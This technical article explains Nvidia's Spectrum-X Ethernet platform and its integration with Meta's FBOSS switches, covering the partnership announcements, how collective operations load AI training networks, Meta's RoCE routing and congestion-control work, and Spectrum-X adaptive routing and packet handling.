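# Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet in Meta's FBOSS Switch Platform

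## What Nvidia and Meta agreed, and the parts involved

On 17 February 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a multiyear partnership to equip Meta's data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). As part of the agreement, Meta will use Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches with the Facebook Open Switching System (FBOSS), the software Meta's engineers wrote to run its data-center switches. Ethernet is the common standard for wired networks, and many companies make equipment for it. Spectrum-X is Nvidia's family of Ethernet switches and network cards for AI, which Nvidia designs to work together in clusters where thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) train or run a single model.

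On networking, Nvidia said in its press release that the partnership includes integrating Spectrum-X switches for FBOSS and that Meta has adopted the Spectrum-X platform "across its infrastructure footprint". The rest of the deal is computing hardware, including "millions" of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, according to the trade publication TechInformed. It also covers Nvidia's Grace central processors (CPUs) and joint work on their successor, Vera, which Meta may deploy at large scale in 2027.

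Meta (2026) published its own statement the same day, with the same phrase about its infrastructure footprint. The statement did not mention FBOSS, switches or the number of GPUs, and it referred readers to Nvidia's newsroom for more. So in February both companies made the vaguer claim about Meta's infrastructure, but only Nvidia said that its switches would work with Meta's switch software. There is no reason to doubt Nvidia's claim, since Meta's engineers had already described such a switch in public.

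"Across its infrastructure footprint" could mean that Spectrum-X is in every Meta data center, or only in several. Meta almost certainly uses other networking hardware too. Four months earlier, Meta's *OCP Summit 2025 The Open Future of Networking Hardware for AI* (2025) had described switches with Broadcom and Cisco chips as the foundation of the company's newest networks. Meta also didn't specify whether the phrase covers only the networks that connect GPUs to one another or also those that carry ordinary traffic between users, servers and storage.

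### A packet's journey from one GPU to another

Following data through a cluster helps show what Meta could be adopting. Suppose a GPU in one server has just computed a gigabyte of numbers that a GPU in another rack needs before it can continue.

The first server contains a network interface card, or NIC, which reads the numbers from the GPU's memory, cuts them into packets of a few kilobytes, puts a destination address at the front of each packet and sends them down a cable. In 2025 Meta introduced optical modules that connect the NICs in its AI servers at 400 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending the whole gigabyte takes at least a fiftieth of a second.

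The cable leads to a switch, a box with dozens of ports. A switch chip inside the box, also called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), reads each packet's address, looks it up in a table and sends the packet out of a port that leads toward the destination. It does this for all ports at once. Nvidia's Spectrum-4 chip can forward 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second each. In a large cluster, the packet crosses several switches before it reaches the second server's NIC, which writes the packet's contents into the second GPU's memory.

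The network operating system runs on a small general-purpose processor inside the switch. It computes routes and writes them into the chip's table, turns ports on and off, and checks for faults. Normally, the packets that GPUs exchange do not pass through it. FBOSS is Meta's network operating system, and it controls chips from different makers through an open programming interface called SAI (Switch Abstraction Interface).

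A customer can buy a switch's chip, box and operating system together from one vendor. Meta instead designs the box, has a manufacturer build it, chooses a chip and runs FBOSS on top, so an Nvidia chip can go into a switch that Nvidia neither designed nor programs. Meta publishes hardware designs through the Open Compute Project (OCP), which it co-founded in 2011 so that companies could share them.

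The network card writes arriving data straight into memory using remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, the receiving machine's processor handles the data and copies it to where a program can use it. RDMA bypasses the processor, which saves time and leaves the processor free for other work. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) does this over an Ethernet network.

RDMA also needs a transport protocol, which is a set of rules for numbering packets, detecting and resending lost ones, and slowing down when the network is full. The network cards do most of this work, so a cluster's behavior depends heavily on equipment outside the switches, and a company can change the transport without replacing its switches. Meta has designed its own transport, which *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026) described in August.

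Engineers sort AI networks by how far they reach:

- A **scale-up** network joins accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) within a rack or a small group. It has the most bandwidth per chip. In Meta's MTIA 300 system, built around the company's own accelerator, each accelerator gets 6.4 terabits per second, or sixteen times the speed of a 400-gigabit card.
- A **scale-out** network joins those groups into a cluster. Meta has built clusters of about 18,000 GPUs that fill an entire data-center building.
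- A **scale-across** network joins clusters in different buildings or regions, so that one training job can use several sites.

The packet in the example crossed a scale-out network, the kind Spectrum-X is mainly used for. Nvidia has a separate technology, NVLink, for scale-up, and an extension of Spectrum-X, Spectrum-XGS, for scale-across. Meta's engineers use the same three terms, so the two companies' statements can be compared on this point.

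### Spectrum switches and the Spectrum-X platform

Spectrum is Nvidia's line of Ethernet switch chips, and Spectrum-X is a larger product that includes them. In a press release, Nvidia (2025) defined Spectrum-X as a platform "consisting of Spectrum-X Ethernet switches and Spectrum-X Ethernet SuperNICs". SuperNIC is Nvidia's term for its network cards for AI. In a July 2026 blog post, Nvidia described the newest generation similarly, saying that the Spectrum-6 chip "combines with" the ConnectX-9 SuperNIC to form Spectrum-X, which also includes networking software.

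The claim that Meta uses a Spectrum switch covers only the middle of a packet's journey. It would be true if Meta bought the chip, put it into a box of its own design, ran FBOSS on it and attached another company's cards. The claim that Meta uses the Spectrum-X platform also means that Nvidia's cards send and receive the packets at either end, and that the cards and switches work together as Nvidia intended.

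Much of what Nvidia advertises depends on that cooperation. For instance, if a switch spreads one transfer over many paths, packets can arrive out of order, and the receiving card has to handle that. Nvidia's best-known performance figure, 95 percent data throughput on a very large AI supercomputer, is also for Spectrum-X. The presence of Spectrum chips in a Meta cluster isn't enough to show that the figure applies there. One would also need to know which cards the cluster uses, which transport they run and which of the switch's features Meta has turned on.

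The distinction also affects how easily Meta can change supplier. Meta can keep FBOSS when it replaces one switch chip with another, although supporting a new chip takes considerable work. If it also came to rely on features that work only between Nvidia's switches and Nvidia's cards, it would have to replace more of the network at once to change supplier.

Nvidia's product names are confusing. It calls the switches in the platform "Spectrum-X Ethernet switches", so a sentence that mentions Spectrum-X may be about switches alone. In the July 2026 post it used "Spectrum-6" for both a chip and a complete switch system. The two networking statements of February 2026 therefore need to be read separately, because the one about FBOSS concerns switches, while the one about Meta's infrastructure footprint concerns the platform, which by Nvidia's definition includes the cards.

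### From October 2025 to October 2026

By February 2026, Nvidia and Meta had already announced that they were putting Nvidia's switch chips under FBOSS. Each company made its own announcement on 13 October 2025, and the two announcements differ.

In the headline of its press release, Nvidia named Meta and the cloud provider Oracle as customers for "Spectrum-X Ethernet Switches", and it wrote in the opening paragraphs that both companies were "standardizing" on them. Further down, it wrote that Oracle would build its supercomputers with Spectrum-X, while Meta would integrate "Spectrum Ethernet switches", without the X, into its network for FBOSS. Gaya Nagarajan, Meta's vice president of networking engineering, also used the term "Spectrum Ethernet" in the release, and named the switch that would contain it, Minipack3N.

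Meta's engineering post of the same day was more exact. It introduced Minipack3N as a switch based on the Spectrum-4 chip, running FBOSS through SAI, and did not use the name Spectrum-X. It also described one of Meta's network designs as open to cards from several vendors. On this evidence, the October 2025 arrangement was a chip purchase that added Nvidia to the companies whose silicon could go into a Meta switch, and "standardizing on Spectrum-X" was Nvidia's interpretation of it.

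The February agreement widened this. It put the switches in a multiyear deal that also covers processors, and it extended the claim from one switch model to Meta's infrastructure in general. Meta also used the platform's name itself, which its engineers had not done in October. In Meta's statement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the companies were bringing "the full NVIDIA platform" to Meta's researchers and engineers. His quotation favors the broader reading, but a chief executive's words in a partnership announcement are weak evidence about which cards are in which servers.

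Nvidia's next chip, Spectrum-6, followed within months. In its July 2026 post, Nvidia named CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the first companies to adopt it, but did not name Meta. On 12 October 2026, *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presented IceCube, a Meta switch that runs FBOSS and comes in two versions, one with a Broadcom chip and one with Spectrum-6. Nvidia announced Meta's adoption of Spectrum-6 the same day. According to *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026), Meta will use the chip in its next AI network, which will connect directly to its Vera Rubin systems, the Nvidia machines that combine Vera CPUs with Rubin GPUs.

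Spectrum-6 forwards 102.4 terabits per second. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026) that this is double the capacity of Spectrum-4, and that the bandwidth of each lane (the individual channels that make up a port) has also doubled. It also reported that the chip can support clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. That figure also depends on Nvidia's multiplane technology, which divides each card's bandwidth among several parallel networks.

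In October 2026 Meta's engineers again named a chip, as they had a year before. The two descriptions can both be true. Nvidia engineers the ConnectX-9 card as part of the Vera Rubin platform, so a cluster that connects Vera Rubin machines through Spectrum-6 switches could well use both Nvidia's cards and its switches. That would meet the hardware part of Nvidia's definition, but the cluster might not run Nvidia's software. Nvidia states that Spectrum-X supports open network operating systems and a choice of RDMA transports, and Meta has its own operating system and transport. Most likely, Meta uses Nvidia's switch chips in some of its networks and Nvidia's cards alongside them in at least some clusters, but how much of Nvidia's networking software it uses is unknown.

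### What the companies have not disclosed

Sharecast News (2026) reported the morning after the announcement that the companies had not disclosed financial terms. The companies also did not say how many switches were involved, when they would be delivered, or what share of Meta's network would run on Nvidia's chips.

The "footprint" may also include equipment that Meta doesn't run itself. Meta will install Nvidia systems in its own data centers and rent capacity from Nvidia Cloud Partners, companies that operate Nvidia equipment. TechInformed pointed out that Nvidia disclosed neither the split between the two nor a schedule of units by year. In a rented cluster, the partner may well choose the switches and the software, so some of Meta's Spectrum-X capacity could be the complete Nvidia platform, without FBOSS. Neither company has given enough detail to confirm this or rule it out.

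Outsiders cannot work out the size of Meta's switch order from its spending plans. Around the time of the deal, Meta told investors to expect capital expenditures of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from $72.22 billion in 2025, but those totals include every kind of infrastructure investment.

Since October 2026 it has been public which Nvidia chip Meta will use next, which Meta switch will carry it and which machines it will connect. The commercial details remain undisclosed. In its results of 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from its data-center business. The data-center figure would include Meta's switches, but they cannot be separated from GPUs or other customers' orders. Nvidia also reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, its rack-scale machine of that generation, had shipped. The Spectrum-6 network could therefore have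 machines to connect, but the shipment does not show when Meta's deployment takes place.

In the legal notice attached to its October 2025 release, Nvidia listed its expectations about arrangements with third parties among the forward-looking statements, and warned that such statements "are not guarantees of future performance". A statement that Meta "will integrate" a switch describes an intention. The switch designs that Meta's engineers have published are stronger evidence, because they show that the company built hardware around Nvidia's chips, but they don't show how many of those switches Meta has bought.

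## Why the network limits an AI cluster

In each step of training, every GPU processes its share of the data and works out how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The GPUs then combine their results over the network, because they are all training the same model. A GPU still waiting for data from the others often has nothing to do, so a slow network wastes time on very expensive machines.

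### Collectives

A collective is a communication step in which many GPUs exchange data and none can continue until it finishes. The way engineers divide the model determines which collectives a job uses. The simplest method, data parallelism, puts a full copy of the model on every GPU and gives each copy different data. After each step, an all-reduce adds up the gradients (the proposed changes to the parameters) so every copy makes the same change.

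Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers often store only a slice of the parameters on each. The GPUs fetch the missing slices as needed with an all-gather. A reduce-scatter then adds up the gradients and leaves each GPU with the totals for its own slice. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the experts are on different GPUs, an all-to-all carries the tokens to them and another brings the results back.

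These operations load a network differently, as Gangidi, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale*, found in Meta's clusters:

| Collective | What each GPU has at the end | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-reduce | The sum of all the GPUs' data | Around a ring, or up and down a tree |
| Reduce-scatter | One slice of that sum | Around a ring |
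| All-gather | All the GPUs' slices, joined together | Around a ring |
| All-to-all | A different piece of data from every other GPU | Between every pair of GPUs, sometimes with many sending to one |

A job usually combines several methods of dividing the work. In *NIXT* (2026), a study of a tool for monitoring collectives, engineers trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 2,048 GPUs. They divided each layer among the eight GPUs of one server and spread the layers over eight groups of GPUs, which leaves room for 32 copies of the model. Most collectives therefore involve only part of the cluster. At Meta, the largest collective had hundreds of GPUs even in jobs with tens of thousands. But the copies must synchronize at the end of each step, so a delay in one group soon delays the rest.

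As Srinivasan and colleagues put it, the slowest transfer sets the pace for the entire job. If a collective consists of 256 transfers and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being late, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will be late and delay the whole collective. Network engineers therefore judge an AI network by its collective completion time, the time until the last transfer finishes, and not by its average speed.

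### How long an all-reduce takes

The most common way to perform a large all-reduce is to arrange the GPUs in a logical ring, each sending only to the next. The GPUs start with equal-sized arrays of gradients, and each cuts its array into as many chunks as there are GPUs. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the process as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.

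With four GPUs, the reduce-scatter takes three rounds. In each round, every GPU sends one chunk to its neighbor and adds the chunk it receives to its own copy. At the end, each GPU has one chunk that contains the sum from all four. The all-gather takes three more rounds, in which the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring until every GPU has all four. Each GPU has then sent six chunks, or one and a half times the size of its original array.

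With N GPUs there are 2(N − 1) rounds, and each GPU sends a chunk of S/N bytes in each. The total time is therefore

T = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B + 2(N − 1)α

where

- T is the time the all-reduce takes, in seconds
- N is the number of GPUs
- S is the size of each GPU's array, in bytes
- B is the bandwidth from each GPU to the next, in bytes per second
- α (alpha) is the fixed delay in each round, in seconds, however small the chunk.

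*Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for the ring algorithm in NCCL, Nvidia's collective communication library. The paper uses the bandwidth and delay of the links between servers because they are slower than the links inside a server. The formula leaves out the time for the additions.

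For a 1-gigabyte array on 256 GPUs, each GPU sends 1.99 gigabytes. This takes about 40 milliseconds if each GPU's network card sends 50 gigabytes per second, the full rate of a 400-gigabit card. If α is 10 microseconds, the 510 rounds add another 5 milliseconds. This value of α is reasonable for Meta's network, where Gangidi and colleagues measured a round trip of about 22 microseconds without congestion.

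Suppose one link runs at half its normal rate. It still has to carry 1.99 gigabytes, which takes about 80 milliseconds, and the other GPUs have to wait for the chunks that pass through it. The average speed of the 256 links falls by only 0.2 percent, but the transfer takes twice as long.

If a training step normally takes one second and includes one such all-reduce, the slow link extends the step to 1.04 seconds. All 256 GPUs are idle for the extra 40 milliseconds, or 3.8 percent of the longer step, which wastes as much computing as leaving about ten GPUs switched off. If the ring belongs to a 16,000-GPU job and all the other GPUs have to wait for it, the loss equals about 610 GPUs.

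This calculation assumes that the GPUs have nothing else to do during the delay. In practice, engineers try to overlap communication with computation, and a GPU doesn't have to wait if delayed data still arrives before it is needed. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that computation at Meta often hides the large data-parallel exchanges well, but often doesn't hide exchanges within a layer at all.

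Exchanges within a layer are also frequent. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs share each layer of a model about the size of GPT-2 and perform a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in one phase of training. By the formula, each GPU would need to send about 59 gigabytes per second, more than a 400-gigabit card can carry. Engineers therefore usually keep such exchanges on the faster links within a server and use the Ethernet network for the rest.

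For small arrays, the delay term matters more than bandwidth. Singhania and colleagues found that all-reduces of 128 kilobytes are typical when a 70-billion-parameter model generates text for a small batch of users. On 32 GPUs with the same cards, sending the data takes about 5 microseconds, but the ring's 62 rounds add 620 microseconds of delay. NCCL can instead use a tree, which needs only about ten rounds. Shortening the network's delays would speed up these all-reduces far more than installing faster cards.

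### How much time clusters lose

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines production traces of five unnamed models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs at an unnamed company. The highest share of training step time spent on communication was 20, 27, 53, 43 and 55 percent for the five models. The share wasted is probably lower, since every distributed job has to communicate and some of that time may overlap with computation.

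*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that, after careful tuning, engineers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer at about 80 percent strong-scaling efficiency. Strong scaling means adding GPUs while keeping the amount of work the same. At 80 percent efficiency, the cluster did the work of about 3,280 GPUs with perfect scaling. Communication was a major cause of the loss, but other inefficiencies also contributed.

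Si and colleagues replaced NCCL with a version that Meta had adapted to its network, and training steps for the Llama 4 models became up to 12 percent shorter. Communication had therefore been taking up a noticeable share of each step, even on hardware that Meta had already tuned. They also reported that jobs on 100,000 GPUs often stop and restart because of hardware faults, so they designed a way for the rest of a job to continue after one group of GPUs fails. They did not say how much of the time lost to these faults was due to the network.

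### Why ordinary Ethernet struggles

In a large cluster, each rack's switch has several uplinks to a second layer of switches, and packets can reach another rack by any of them. Ethernet switches usually choose an uplink with equal-cost multipath (ECMP). The switch chip takes five fields from the packet's header (the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the protocol) and computes a hash, a number that determines the uplink. Packets from the same flow have the same five fields, so they all take the same path and arrive in order, which standard RoCE relies on.

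ECMP works well when thousands of small flows share a network, because its random path choices roughly even out. AI training has few flows, and each can fill a network card's link for milliseconds at a time. In Meta's 128-GPU jobs, each GPU averaged only four queue pairs (RDMA connections) for an all-reduce.

Suppose eight such flows leave a rack with eight uplinks, each just fast enough for one flow. There are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign the flows, and only 40,320 of them put every flow on its own uplink. A random hash avoids collisions only 0.24 percent of the time. On average, nearly three uplinks carry no flows. About half the time, at least one uplink carries three or more, and each flow on it gets a third of its normal bandwidth or less. If one of those flows is part of the ring above, the 40-millisecond transfer takes at least 120 milliseconds. The same GPUs also tend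 to exchange data in the same pattern at every step, so an unlucky assignment can slow a job repeatedly.

Traffic doesn't balance perfectly across links even when there are many flows. When Gangidi and colleagues simulated 1,000 flows on 16 links, the busiest link had on average over 1.2 times the mean number of flows, and they wrote that the imbalance was much worse in real jobs.

Uneven traffic fills the queues in switches, and a switch normally drops packets when a queue runs out of space. Drops hurt RoCE performance. In Meta's network, a sender that lost one packet had to resend that packet and everything sent after it. Operators therefore use Priority Flow Control (PFC) to prevent drops. When a queue is nearly full, the switch sends a pause message to the device upstream, which stops transmitting until the queue has drained.

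A pause applies to a whole class of traffic on a link. If sixteen GPUs send to one at the same time, the last switch pauses the switch before it. That switch then has to hold back every packet of that class on the link, including packets for idle destinations. Its queues fill, it pauses the devices behind it, and the congestion spreads to GPUs that were not sending to the busy one.

Gangidi and colleagues reproduced this with a traffic generator on a 400-gigabit network. The receiving rack's switch sent 350,000 pauses per second to the second layer, which sent 183,000 per second to the senders' racks, and the sending cards were paused 10 percent of the time. The test was deliberately severe, though, and PFC storms, in which pauses spread and halt large parts of a network, seem to be rare. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports none in more than two years of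 running Nvidia's own networks, which also use PFC. Short, unpredictable delays are probably a more common problem for AI training.

Operators can reduce the need for pauses by making senders slow down earlier. The usual method for RoCE is DCQCN (Data Center Quantized Congestion Notification). A switch marks packets when its queue passes a threshold, and the receiving card then notifies the sending card, which reduces its rate and later raises it again.

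Slowing senders when a queue passes a threshold works better for long, steady transfers than for short bursts. At 800 gigabits per second, according to Khashab and colleagues, a flow of a few to tens of megabytes finishes in around 100 microseconds, or fewer than five round trips in a network like Meta's. By the time the sender slows down, the burst may be nearly over, and the sender may still be slow when the next one starts. A low threshold slows senders for queues that would have emptied anyway, but with a high one, PFC may have to act before the senders slow down.

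When Meta's engineers lowered the threshold from 5 megabytes to between 300 and 600 kilobytes, a 32-GPU all-reduce took about 5 percent longer. They then adjusted the cards' settings for a 128-GPU all-to-all, which improved performance by about 3 percent, but pauses and similar signs of congestion became two to three times worse.

### How Meta built its RoCE network

Meta considered proprietary networks such as InfiniBand but chose RoCE. Its training programs already used RDMA, so they needed little change. Meta could also reuse many of its Ethernet designs and tools, and several vendors supported the standard. The company put GPU traffic on a "backend" network, separate from the one for storage and logging, so engineers could change the backend without disturbing the rest of the data center.

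The first clusters had a few racks around one central switch. Meta soon replaced this with AI zones, each with a layer of rack switches and a second layer of switches with large buffers. Training language models required more GPUs than one zone could hold, so Meta added a third layer to join the zones in a building. The links between zones were oversubscribed, meaning they could not carry all the traffic the GPUs could send at once. Si and colleagues later reported that the ratio was 1:7 for Llama 3. Meta's scheduler tried to place jobs so that little traffic had to cross between zones.

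By 2024, Meta had a RoCE cluster of 24,000 GPUs and had used 16,000 of them to train a large version of Llama 3. It had also published designs for up to 32,000 GPUs. Meta (2024) called networks like this the foundation for training models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

#### Routing

Meta's engineers started with ECMP, which performed poorly for the reasons above. In the early years they deployed path pinning, which chose a fixed path for each packet based on its destination's position in the rack. This worked when one job filled a rack and nothing was broken, which was rare. Jobs that used only part of a rack loaded its uplinks unevenly, and training performance fell by more than 30 percent in the worst cases. Failed links caused further collisions.

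As a stopgap, Meta doubled the bandwidth of the rack switches' uplinks. The spare capacity made collisions less harmful, but Meta had to pay for twice as much network.

The engineers then returned to ECMP and gave it more flows to distribute. They had the collective library split the traffic between any two network cards across several queue pairs. Some queue pairs still had identical header fields, so the engineers also configured the switches to include the queue pair's number in the hash. Together, these changes improved all-reduce performance by up to 40 percent over plain ECMP. Language models needed 16 queue pairs, while recommendation models needed four. Hashing still left some links busier than others.

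Meta next built a central controller that collected data on traffic, jobs and working links, and periodically recomputed the routes, for example every 30 seconds. In a benchmark, it loaded all links to about 80 percent, while the improved ECMP loaded them to between 40 and 90 percent. All-reduce and all-to-all ran 5 to 10 percent faster. In one zone with this controller, Meta cut the extra uplink capacity from 100 percent to 12.5 percent without losing performance, which may have been worth more than the speed gain.

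However, the controller did badly when several links failed at once, which happened more often than Meta had expected. It was also complex to run. Meta used it in most clusters for recommendation models, where the zones were smaller, and kept the improved ECMP for building-sized networks. Both methods needed particular features in the switch chip, so the choice of chip also limited how Meta could route traffic. The improved ECMP needed a customizable hash, and the controller needed a table in which it could override normal routes.

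Finally, Meta tested flowlet switching, in which the switch waits for a short gap in a flow and then moves the flow to a less busy link. In early tests, it matched the controller's performance with less work for operators. McClure, Cohen and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic about such methods because, they argued, most AI traffic is in long flows without idle periods. Meta's own measurements showed bursts with pauses between them, so how well flowlet switching works may depend on the workload. In McClure and colleagues' simulations, distributing individual packets over many paths, as Nvidia's Spectrum-X does, worked better than keeping whole flows, or large parts of them, on one path.

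#### Congestion

On its 200-gigabit networks, Meta kept DCQCN with high thresholds and let queues build up in the second layer's large buffers. When it moved to 400 gigabits, performance got worse, and its engineers found bugs in the network cards' new DCQCN firmware. They turned DCQCN off and relied on PFC, while the collective library limited how much data was on the network.

In NCCL, a sender may transmit only after the receiver sends a clear-to-send message to show that it has a free buffer. Meta tuned the number and size of these buffers and gave clear-to-send messages priority in the switches. When the engineers repeated the test with sixteen senders using an NCCL collective, there were no pauses. In four years, they had also not seen training traffic cause the second layer to persistently pause the rack switches.

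This is good evidence that ordinary Ethernet can support large training jobs. But it took years of work on both the network and the library, and Gangidi and colleagues cautioned that the method may not suit every system, because its success may depend on the relative speeds of the GPUs and the network.

For Llama 4, Si and colleagues described a single RoCE network for more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta reduced the oversubscription between zones from 1:7 to 1:2.8, but distance had become a larger problem, because latency between buildings was 30 times as high as within a rack. Meta still kept DCQCN off. Its new library sent data directly between the GPUs' working memory instead of through NCCL's intermediate buffers. Those buffers had also limited how much a sender could transmit at once, so the engineers set explicit limits, which were higher for more distant GPUs. These limits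 and further switch tuning reduced the buildup in switch buffers about tenfold compared with Llama 3 training. In August 2026 Meta followed this with MetaRoCE, its own transport protocol, which does not need PFC.

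## How Spectrum-X spreads traffic and controls congestion

Spectrum-X chooses paths and sets sending rates in hardware, whereas Meta's engineers relied largely on software to make ordinary Ethernet work for AI training. Khashab and colleagues at Nvidia describe three control loops in a paper published in May 2026 and revised in October. Each loop measures something about the network, adjusts the traffic and measures again.

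| Loop | Location | Signal | Decision | Reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive routing | Switch chip | Length of the switch's own queues | Which port each packet leaves by | Hundreds of nanoseconds |
| Congestion control | Sending card | Round-trip times, and marks from switches | How fast to send | About a round trip |
| Plane load balancing | Sending card | Congestion on each plane, and the card's own queues | Which plane each packet takes | Each packet for local queues, a few round trips for a distant fault |

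Nvidia keeps the loops separate because they run at very different speeds. If a card slowed down every time a queue grew for a microsecond, it would react to congestion the switch was already clearing and still be sending slowly after the queue had drained.

### Adaptive routing in the switch

Suppose again that a GPU sends a gigabyte to a GPU in another rack. At 4,096 bytes of data per packet, that is about 244,000 packets. The card sends them to a leaf switch, the first switch on the way, which has uplinks to many spine switches. Every spine switch has a link to the destination's leaf switch, so each packet can take any uplink.

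A Spectrum-X switch chooses an uplink for each packet, whereas ECMP would send all 244,000 packets of a single flow over the same uplink. The switch checks the queue length at every eligible port more than a million times a second and sends each packet to one of the least congested. It keeps no record of individual flows, so it doesn't need more memory as their number grows.

The ideal version of this rule is called join-the-shortest-queue. Nvidia's chips approximate it by sorting queues into a few levels of fullness. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (McClure et al., 2025) simulates Spectrum-X with four levels: less than 5 percent full, 5 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent, and more than 20 percent. The simulated switch picks at random among the ports in the lowest level that contains any. If four uplinks with 800-kilobyte buffers hold 20, 35, 60 and 170 kilobytes, the first two are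 less than 5 percent full, so each has an even chance of getting the next packet.

The coarse approximation of join-the-shortest-queue surprisingly works better in simulation than the exact rule. In *Ofan*, McClure, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a three-tier network in which every card sends to one other card at full speed. They proved that under the exact rule, the queues on the way down to the destination grow in proportion to message size. The cards in a collective send packets of equal size at equal rates, so packets keep reaching the leaf switch in the same order, and each flow can end up on the same uplink every time, much as it would with ECMP. In the simulations of the coarser rule, queues grew roughly with the square root of message size.

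Those queues still grow because a leaf switch has information only about its own ports. A spine usually has just one route down to each leaf, so the choice of spine determines the rest of the path. Suppose leaf switches A and B each have one uplink to spine 1 and one to spine 2, and each sends half its traffic to leaf C and half to leaf D. If both send everything for C through spine 1 and everything for D through spine 2, all four uplinks carry equal loads, so neither leaf detects an imbalance. But spine 1 now receives twice as much traffic for C as its link to C can carry, while its link to D is idle. Likewise, spine 2's link to D is overloaded while its link to C is idle.

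As a remedy, *Ofan* proposes that the switch rotate the packets for each destination leaf across all the uplinks. In a network of 65,000 GPUs, the counters for this rotation would take only 2.5 kilobytes of memory in each leaf switch. When every card in a simulated 432-node network sent 1-megabyte messages at full speed, this method used about 99 percent of the network's capacity, while the model of Nvidia's adaptive routing used less than 95 percent. McClure and colleagues fitted a version of the method onto an Intel switch chip but could only simulate its performance on a cluster. Two of them work at Nvidia, and one, Mark Silberstein, also co-wrote the Spectrum-X paper, so the company presumably knows about the limitation.

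Adaptive routing also helps network operators detect faults. Since it loads a leaf's uplinks almost equally, an uplink that carries noticeably more or less traffic than the others is probably a sign of a problem. Khashab and colleagues use this to find broken hardware, misconfigured cards and software bugs.

Nvidia's *Equal Cost Multipath Load Sharing*, a page of documentation for its Cumulus Linux network operating system, states that adaptive routing works only for RoCE traffic with a single destination. It gives a fixed interval of one microsecond for changing the choice of port, which is longer than the "hundreds of nanoseconds" in Nvidia's blog. It also states that the Spectrum-4 switch supports adaptive routing on 200- and 400-gigabit links but not on 800-gigabit ones. To use adaptive routing, an operator would therefore have to split the switch's 800-gigabit ports into slower ones.

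### Congestion control at the sender

Adaptive routing can't help when too many GPUs send to one, because all the packets have to leave the last switch by the same port. If eight cards each send 400 gigabits per second to a card with a 400-gigabit link, 3.5 megabytes pile up every 10 microseconds. The only lasting solution is for the senders to slow down, in this case to 50 gigabits per second each.

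The sending card decides when to slow down by transmitting small probe packets and timing the replies. If a round trip normally takes 20 microseconds and now takes 35, the extra 15 were probably spent in queues. The card compares the result with a target, which it also adjusts as conditions change, and raises or lowers its sending rate. Khashab and colleagues leave out the exact rules for these adjustments, so other engineers could not reproduce them from the paper.

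The second signal comes from the switches, which mark packets as they do for DCQCN. But Nvidia sets the marking threshold high enough to give adaptive routing time to move packets to other ports first, so a mark means that spreading the traffic was not enough. Nvidia designs its networks to be non-blocking, with as much bandwidth going up from each leaf switch as coming in from its cards. Marks should be rare when such a network is healthy. They become useful when links fail and the remaining ones can't carry all the traffic.

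Nvidia has changed how it describes congestion control in Spectrum-X. Its *Networking for the Era of AI* (2025) called marking "insufficient" for AI over Ethernet, because the warning could arrive after the buffers had overflowed, and said that the switches instead send the cards telemetry. In the 2026 paper, Spectrum-X does use marking, but only for congestion inside the network, while probes handle congestion at the destination.

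Probes also detect a receiver that is slow for reasons unrelated to the network. If a GPU or the connection inside its server can't accept data fast enough, packets back up first in the receiving card and then in the switch. The probes then take longer to return, so the senders slow down before the congestion spreads to other GPUs, but someone still has to repair the slow server.

A sender cannot react to congestion until a signal comes back to it. Meta measured an uncongested round trip at 22 microseconds, and a 400-gigabit card sends another 1.1 megabytes in that time. The switches need enough buffer space to hold that data, or a way to stop it from arriving.

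### Out-of-order packets and lossless Ethernet

When a switch sends consecutive packets over different uplinks, they can arrive out of order. For example, if packet 4 waits behind 40 kilobytes of other traffic on a 400-gigabit link, it is delayed by 0.8 microseconds. At full speed, the card can send nine more packets in that time, and several of them may arrive before packet 4 if their queues are empty.

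Standard RoCE treats a gap in the sequence as a loss and resends packets, so adaptive routing would slow it down. Nvidia solves this with direct data placement, in which the receiving card writes each packet's data to its final position in the GPU's memory as soon as the packet arrives. The third packet's data, for instance, goes 8,192 bytes past the start of the transfer's space in memory, whether or not the first two packets have arrived. The GPU can't continue until it has the complete gigabyte, so the order in which the packets arrive doesn't matter.

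To place packets this way, the card has to know where each one belongs without relying on earlier packets. One solution is to put the memory address in every packet. Araujo, Chow and colleagues describe a protocol that does this, MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia developed MRC together as an extension of RoCE, and OpenAI has used it to train its models.

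A harder problem is deciding when a packet is lost. If packets 1 to 3 and 5 to 13 have arrived, packet 4 may have been dropped or may just be late. Resending it too soon wastes bandwidth, and waiting too long delays the whole collective. Nvidia avoids most of these decisions by using PFC to keep the network lossless. In a healthy network, a missing packet is therefore almost certainly late, but packets are still lost when links fail.

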